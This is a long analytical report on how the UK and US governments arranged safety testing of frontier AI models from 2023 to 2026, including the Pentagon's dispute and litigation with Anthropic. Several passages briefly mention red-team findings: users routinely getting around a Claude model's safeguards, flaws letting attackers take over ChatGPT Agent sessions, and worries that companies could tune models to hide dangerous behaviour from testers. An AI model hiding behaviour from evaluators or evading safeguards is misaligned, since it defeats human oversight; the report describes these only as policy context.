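In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let a new government task force test its latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak's request was more specific than the White House's. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

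His officials then had to work out what that meant. They asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine how a model worked inside instead of only prompting it. The companies refused, since a company that gave its weights to one government would find it hard to refuse the next. Officials realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and dropped the request. They decided that good relations with the companies mattered more than getting the weights, because they needed the companies' cooperation to test anything.

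If government testers worked on a company's own computers, its staff could watch the questions and adjust the model to hide dangerous behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the theory that a model able to give expert laboratory advice about the harmless virus could also do so about the dangerous one. This is a sensible way to measure what a model knows, but it is less useful for finding out whether the model's safeguards would block a question about the dangerous virus.

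Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute around the time of his international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments and companies at the summit reached an agreement on testing. The law firm Pinsent Masons said that under the agreement, governments would build their own capacity to run tests and each would develop its own approach to regulation.

The UK government gave up its main threat, legislation, almost immediately. Soon after the testing deal, technology secretary Michelle Donelan praised the "landmark agreement" to a committee of MPs but confirmed that there would be no AI bill in that session, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A company that refused a test could therefore be confident that no British law would follow for some time.

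### The complaints of 2024 and access since

By February 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. China Daily reported that people close to the companies had told the Financial Times that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed that governments should test models before release. Both sides could be right, because a company can agree to a test without promising to act on the results.

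That spring, press reports suggested that some developers had not given the institute the access it expected. In May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. The MPs were relying on what they called "suggestions". They wrote that a lack of access would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission, Computer Weekly reported.

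The reports were at least partly right that little testing took place before release, but there was some cooperation. TIME later found that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its February 2024 launch. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, and TIME could identify three that it had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The institute had become more useful to the companies by then. It had £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, but this did not signal a tougher line with the industry. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the change would help "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025).

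By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

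This is much better access than MPs described in 2024, but each company still decides which models to share and when. In January 2025 the government accepted that it needed AI legislation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* explains that the government also planned to give the institute a statutory basis. In the October answer, the minister still described the testing as voluntary.

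### The American agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute, later known as CAISI, was created after Biden's order and housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding.

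The companies may have signed the agreements with SB 1047, a California bill, in mind. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned the bill, which state legislators were finishing passing that week. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo audits. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, and an agreement with a federal institute supported that argument. But the bill cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned the talks at the start of August, and Anthropic had given the amended bill cautious support by the time of the agreements. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later, and both agreements continued.

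The companies also benefit directly from the testers' access to national security information. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* makes this point about such institutes in general. Companies can tell customers that experts without a financial stake in the product have examined it. The governments learn early what the most capable models can do and get practice testing them.

Little is public about the terms of the testing agreements. NIST's announcement describes their purpose but gives no minimum time for testing, no deadline for a report and no rule on publishing the results. The British institute often keeps its results, and what the company did about them, private for security and intellectual property reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company ignored a serious warning.

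A bad test result cannot by itself delay a release in either country. The institutes can only persuade, and a company might listen because its own safety policy requires it or because it fears blame later. In 2024, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. The finding was not a strong reason to hold back that model in particular, since people were also getting around its competitors' safeguards.

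Testing can still lead to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Fixing a flaw in a released product costs far less than postponing a launch, so the cost, C in the rule, was low enough for OpenAI to act without a threat.

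Testers are also limited in what they can learn. Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that its methods could find dangers but could not rule them out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, which draws on interviews with evaluators, reports that they have difficulty judging whether a model has unexpected abilities when they lack information about its training data. Many of those interviewed thought that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. A model released after a government test has not necessarily been found safe, even if the company's announcement gives that impression.

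By May 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI had also joined the American scheme, agreeing to give US officials early access to new models (Olson, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*).

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check on the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for answers in material that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

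The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI was highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, was lowest at 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 for those that signed that September.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
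|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products, such as disclosing what their models can do, which customers want to know. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, on the basis of their August 2024 agreements. The 2023 promise alone had apparently not led any other signatory to do anything comparable publicly.

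Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The detailed results also give 22.9 percent, but the average could not exceed 20.8 percent if 11 companies scored zero and no other company met more than two of the three requirements.) The low scores are hard to interpret because companies have good reason not to disclose security details that could help thieves. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

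Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping users to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, but only eight of the 16 made models that produced either. A company could also earn a point for a helpful step while doing something else that undermined it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

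So the study measures what companies disclosed well, but what they did less well. Public documents can show that a company has a policy and when it published it, but not whether staff follow the policy when a launch is late, or whether the company would have done the same without promising anything. NIH had the same difficulty with biotechnology companies in the early 1980s. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months. That would have made the 2023 promises easier to check, but the White House would still have needed something to withhold from a company that reported nothing.

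### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies as well as the main American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

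This last promise went further than anything in the White House text because it committed companies to stopping in some circumstances. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tracked the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025 it had found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Publication is the easiest part of the pledge to check, and the other eight companies had either published no framework by the deadline or published nothing that METR counted. METR described what the 12 frameworks had in common, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, but comparing documents could not establish whether the companies followed their frameworks.

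The best-known dispute was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company released in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises, as reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google DeepMind had shared the model with the UK institute, but not before its release. Google had called the March version experimental and argued that its full safety report could wait for general release, although the public could already use the model. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that campaigners worried this was a new way around the commitments.

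The lawmakers had a stronger case on openness than on access. The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, and a report published weeks after a model's public release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model. On access, the signatories had agreed only to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, took part in their risk assessments, not to give every model to a government before release. Google could therefore release a model without first giving it to the UK institute and not clearly break the Seoul text. Neither the lawmakers nor the institute could penalize a company that did break it.

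### Federal land for data centres

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden offered federal land, with enforceable conditions, to AI companies that needed sites and electricity for enormous data centres. In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that they could lease to private developers. The departments were to choose winning proposals by 30 June 2025, and the data centres were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

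The departments had to write several safety and security duties into the leases, as far as the law allowed:

- Developers would follow government-selected standards for protecting their buildings, computers and model weights.
- The owner or operator of the data centre would sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models for national security and other serious risks.
- Developers would work with the government on regular assessments of what models developed on the site meant for national security.
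- They would report their investors, and keep out anyone the departments considered a security risk.

The evaluation duty covered any model developed, modified, stored or run at the site, so a company could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers. Because these conditions would have been terms of a lease, a company that breached them could have lost its right to use the site, much as a telephone company could lose its licence for breaking Team Telecom's terms.

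The terms still gave the government no veto over a model. A developer had to take part in evaluations but did not have to postpone a release if they went badly. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed testing agreements, so this part of the deal would have added little to their obligations. The requirement to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour would probably have cost more.

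It is uncertain how many companies would have accepted the offer. They would have paid market value for the land and covered the government's costs, so the main attraction was a suitable site with help getting permits. A company that could find private land with a power supply had no need to accept the conditions. But power was scarce enough in the winter of 2025 that some might have accepted anyway.

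The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and asked companies for information, but it had not chosen any developers when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July. No lease under Biden's terms appears to have been signed. Trump's replacement order still gave priority to federal land for data centres and added financial support for qualifying projects, according to Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*. It did not require companies to let the government evaluate their models. On 24 July the Energy Department announced four sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, so companies could now seek much the same land without agreeing to evaluations.

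## Government purchasing and the legal limits of pressure, 2025 to 2026

Federal agencies also buy AI systems, and each purchase gives officials a chance to set terms. The Pentagon used that chance to press Anthropic to remove restrictions on its model. When the company refused, officials tried to cut it off from much of its other business.

### What a purchase contract can require

A government contract can include conditions that no law imposes, because the seller agrees to them. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer does. A supplier that breaks a term can lose the contract, and in serious cases officials can bar it from federal work. But the terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and they usually cover only what the government buys.

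The White House budget office writes the main federal rules on buying AI. In an April 2025 memorandum, it told agencies to prefer American products, avoid depending on a single supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on the agencies' private data without consent. That July, Trump added in Executive Order 14319 that agencies should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. No law requires this of chatbots sold to the public. In December, the budget office listed what agencies should ask suppliers for, including technical documentation, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. None of these rules requires suppliers to delay a model's public release or give the model to government safety testers first.

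On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the product, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many civilian agencies, proposed a similar term.

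### Why a big company can refuse

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon did not have to spend the full amount, which averages $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so $100 million would have been about 0.7 percent of its annual revenue. It would be 20 percent for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

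Accepting a condition also costs a larger company more. Suppose officials want a company to hold back a product for a month, at a cost of 1 percent of its annual revenue. The smaller company would lose $5 million and would accept that loss to keep a contract worth $100 million a year. Anthropic would lose $140 million, so it would do better to give up the contract, even if every dollar of it were profit. In the rule C ≤ B + pL, C grows with the company while the value of the contract stays the same.

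Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the contract's ceiling, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Reports of the company's market value range from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion.

Some companies want federal customers for reasons other than immediate revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic offered its model, Claude, to all three branches of government for $1 per agency. Anthropic was presumably hoping for experience, reputation or later sales, which officials can also withhold.

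### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its ordinary customers, and allowed them to use the model for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. Throughout, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

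In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

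Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to a private company restricting the armed forces beyond what the law required. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, later made the general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical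 technology creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets officials shut a supplier out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

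Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

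On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations, each under a different statute. The difference in wording later decided much of the litigation.

- Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" technology the government uses.

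The bargaining continued even then. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation did to contractors

Agencies with no military role, including the Treasury and the federal housing regulator, dropped Claude within days. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and applied the ban to contractors' defence work. Contractors therefore had to check whether their own or their subcontractors' software contained Claude.

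More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had no clear guidance on what they had to do.

In its own lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between 50 and 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. No court has awarded damages based on this estimate. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon contract could have paid in a year. Anthropic hardly depended on the Pentagon, but Hegseth greatly increased the pressure on it by using the dependence of other contractors. His original post went further. As worded, it would have stopped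 Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from supplying Anthropic with computing power.

Anthropic still did not accept the term. It told the court that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, so C was extremely high. The government's need for the technology also made the threat less convincing. CNBC found that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos.

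Here the state was using its buying power to loosen a developer's safety restrictions, whereas President Biden's data-centre leases would have added safety evaluations. Governments can use this kind of pressure to promote either caution or speed. If a company accepts one administration's safety terms to win business, the next administration may ask for the opposite.

### Two courts, two answers

Mayer Brown (2026) reported that Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, it challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the FASCSA designation.

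| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspends the social media orders and the section 3252 designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Leaves the FASCSA designation in force but agrees to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the FASCSA designation by two votes to one |

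In April the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* gives the later majority's reasoning, but the judges' emphasis on the war was already clear in the April order.

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, violating its First Amendment right to free speech. Her best evidence was the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had complained in his risk assessment of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that officials had violated the company's right to due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond.

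Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The record contained no discussion of milder measures.

The technical claims were also weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that the company could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

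Anthropic lost one important argument, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Lin said the company had not done enough to show this. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as long as it did so in the ordinary way.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, FASCSA, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that FASCSA covers "any person" and that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks is enough. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the free speech claim because he concluded that the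 Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its statements about AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The two rulings are partly compatible, because "adversary" is narrower than "any person". They conflict over why officials acted. Lin has the better evidence on that question, because Michael's complaints about the press are hard to explain if only the contract term mattered. The majority has a good point about future versions, since a buyer cannot easily see what training has put into a model, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it.

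Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied in the California case that ordinary cancellation would not remove Claude from subcontractors' work. The concern is reasonable, but Lin noted that Michael's assessment never mentioned it and that the normal rules for barring suppliers also cover most subcontracts.

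On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rarely rehear cases.

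The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the FASCSA designation remained in force. The California ruling still protected Anthropic from the wider boycott and from Trump's order to all agencies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had expected the government to appeal it. The remaining designation is enough to create a legal risk for defence contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that companies using Claude in government work could breach their contracts. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

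The September ruling may matter to other developers, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that officials may now be able to use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

### Four Supreme Court cases on informal pressure

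Hegseth made his threats openly, so Lin had many statements to quote. An official who phones a laboratory and asks it to delay a model leaves less evidence, but the First Amendment can still apply. The law on such pressure comes mainly from cases about books, charities, insurance and social media.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that the Rhode Island legislature had created to protect young people from obscene books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent a distributor notices that listed objectionable titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to see what he had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats"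 of prosecution. An official can therefore break the law without the power to give orders, though the Court left room for officials to consult a business in good faith about how to obey the law. A request to delay a model is legally riskier when it comes from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who helps lead Trump's AI task force, than when it comes from a government scientist.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned money that Congress had offered to groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would make it harder to work with prostitutes. The Supreme Court struck the condition down, holding that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. An agency that buys a model can therefore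 insist on testing it, but could not require the laboratory to declare that AI development should slow down, or to stop criticising federal policy, as a condition of the contract.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the closest precedent for a modern regulator's private request. The association alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance companies in New York, told the London insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not coerce a private company into punishing someone else's speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took her words as a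 threat. An official could therefore explain to a laboratory why a model is dangerous, but she should not mention a pending investigation or permit in the same conversation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be for anyone other than the company under pressure to sue. Two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The users had not shown that a particular official was likely to cause a particular platform to restrict their posts again, and platforms had their own reasons for removing such material. If a laboratory quietly agrees to delay a model, its customers would have the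 same trouble proving that an official caused the delay. The laboratory could sue more easily, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

All four cases are about speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the encryption litigation of the 1990s, judges gave some protection to a mathematician's published code. The argument that a release is speech is stronger for a model whose answers offend officials than for one that can break into computer systems. If a release is not speech, the First Amendment protects a laboratory less against a request to delay it, though it would still protect the laboratory from punishment for complaining about the request.

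### When a court can review a request

The Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts set aside federal agency actions that are unlawful or arbitrary, whether or not they involve speech. Courts can usually do so only once an action is final, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

Lin applied this test to Hegseth's social media post. The government argued that he could not have meant to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic, because he plainly lacked the power to do so. She held that the ban was final anyway, because Hegseth had spoken for the whole department, had demanded immediate compliance, and could have enforced the ban by quietly giving contracts to other companies. She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an order unreviewable, officials could escape review by exceeding their powers. But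 she found that the record did not show that some other agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, had made a final decision when they began removing Claude.

By this reasoning, a court could probably review a Commerce Department letter telling a laboratory not to release a model until testers had finished, even if no statute allowed it. It probably could not review a phone call asking whether the laboratory might consider waiting two weeks. Many requests fall between these two, and whether a court could review them would depend on whether the laboratory could really refuse. An agency that can withhold an export licence differs from one that can only ask, so the directive Anthropic received in June 2026 raises separate questions.

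The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that wants to challenge a presidential request must therefore wait until an agency acts on it or bring a constitutional claim. This makes it convenient to apply informal pressure from the White House.

### Whether officials should use informal pressure at all

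Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended the practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that when an industry is changing quickly, officials often know too little to write a good rule, and a bad rule can last for decades. A warning takes effect sooner, and officials can drop it when they learn more. His argument fits AI well because a company can release a model long before an agency could finish writing a rule for it. Government testers may also know of a danger that they can't describe in public, and a private conversation lets them explain it to the people who can fix it.

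Informal government requests can also be defended on the ground that companies consent to them. Brian Fletcher, who represented the government in *Murthy*, told the justices that officials may inform, persuade and criticise as long as they do not coerce. A large AI company has lawyers and political allies, so its agreement to a short delay may well be voluntary. Some companies would prefer a quiet request to a public order that frightens customers.

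Derek Bambauer, also a law professor, argued against government pressure on internet companies in *Against Jawboning* (2015). He objected that officials were getting results they had no clear legal power to demand while avoiding responsibility for them. A company that receives such a request has no published standard to meet, so it cannot tell when it has done enough, and it has nobody to appeal to. Officials can also ask far more of one company than of its competitor, as critics said when President Kennedy singled out the steelmakers in 1962.

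Anthropic's experience partly supports this objection. The company's opponent in the negotiations wrote the risk assessment against it, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. He was not a neutral observer, and Lin did not rule on that claim. But without a standard that applied to both companies, outsiders could not check whether officials had treated them alike.

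Wu's defence is strongest for a short request about a specific danger, from an official who has no other business with the company. It is much weaker when the official is negotiating a contract with the company, as Michael was. Publishing the request afterwards, with the reasons and the names of every company that received it, would answer part of Bambauer's objection without slowing the process much.

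## Government control of model releases, June to August 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for government testing of new models. His officials had argued for weeks about how strict the testing should be and whether companies could refuse it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Within a month of the order, before the scheme existed, the Commerce Department had used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models and two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

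### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", so one that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, and several other officials. Trump gave officials until 1 August to set the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so in June nobody could say for certain which models the order covered.

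A developer may ask officials whether a model will qualify while the model is still being built. Under the text the White House issued, the government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

The window was 90 days in an earlier version, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The law firm adds that the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners have had it, so the public's wait can be longer than 30 days. If the partners had a model to themselves for two weeks, the public would wait 44 days.

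Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the testing process and to consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department. In the order, he did not say which agency would do the testing, and he did not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had been testing companies' models since 2024.

Trump's statement that this part of the order authorises no mandatory licensing means only that officials cannot use the order as the source of a licensing power. Under another clause, agencies keep every power that Congress has already given them, so the Commerce Department can require export licences under a statute without relying on the order.

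The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer stayed out, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also said that a government office holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

### Fable 5's first three days

Since April, Anthropic had been consulting officials about who could use its Mythos models. It first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial companies, in a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in their own systems before hackers found them. It then gave access to about 40 more American software companies.

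The arrangement came under strain when Anthropic expanded it abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

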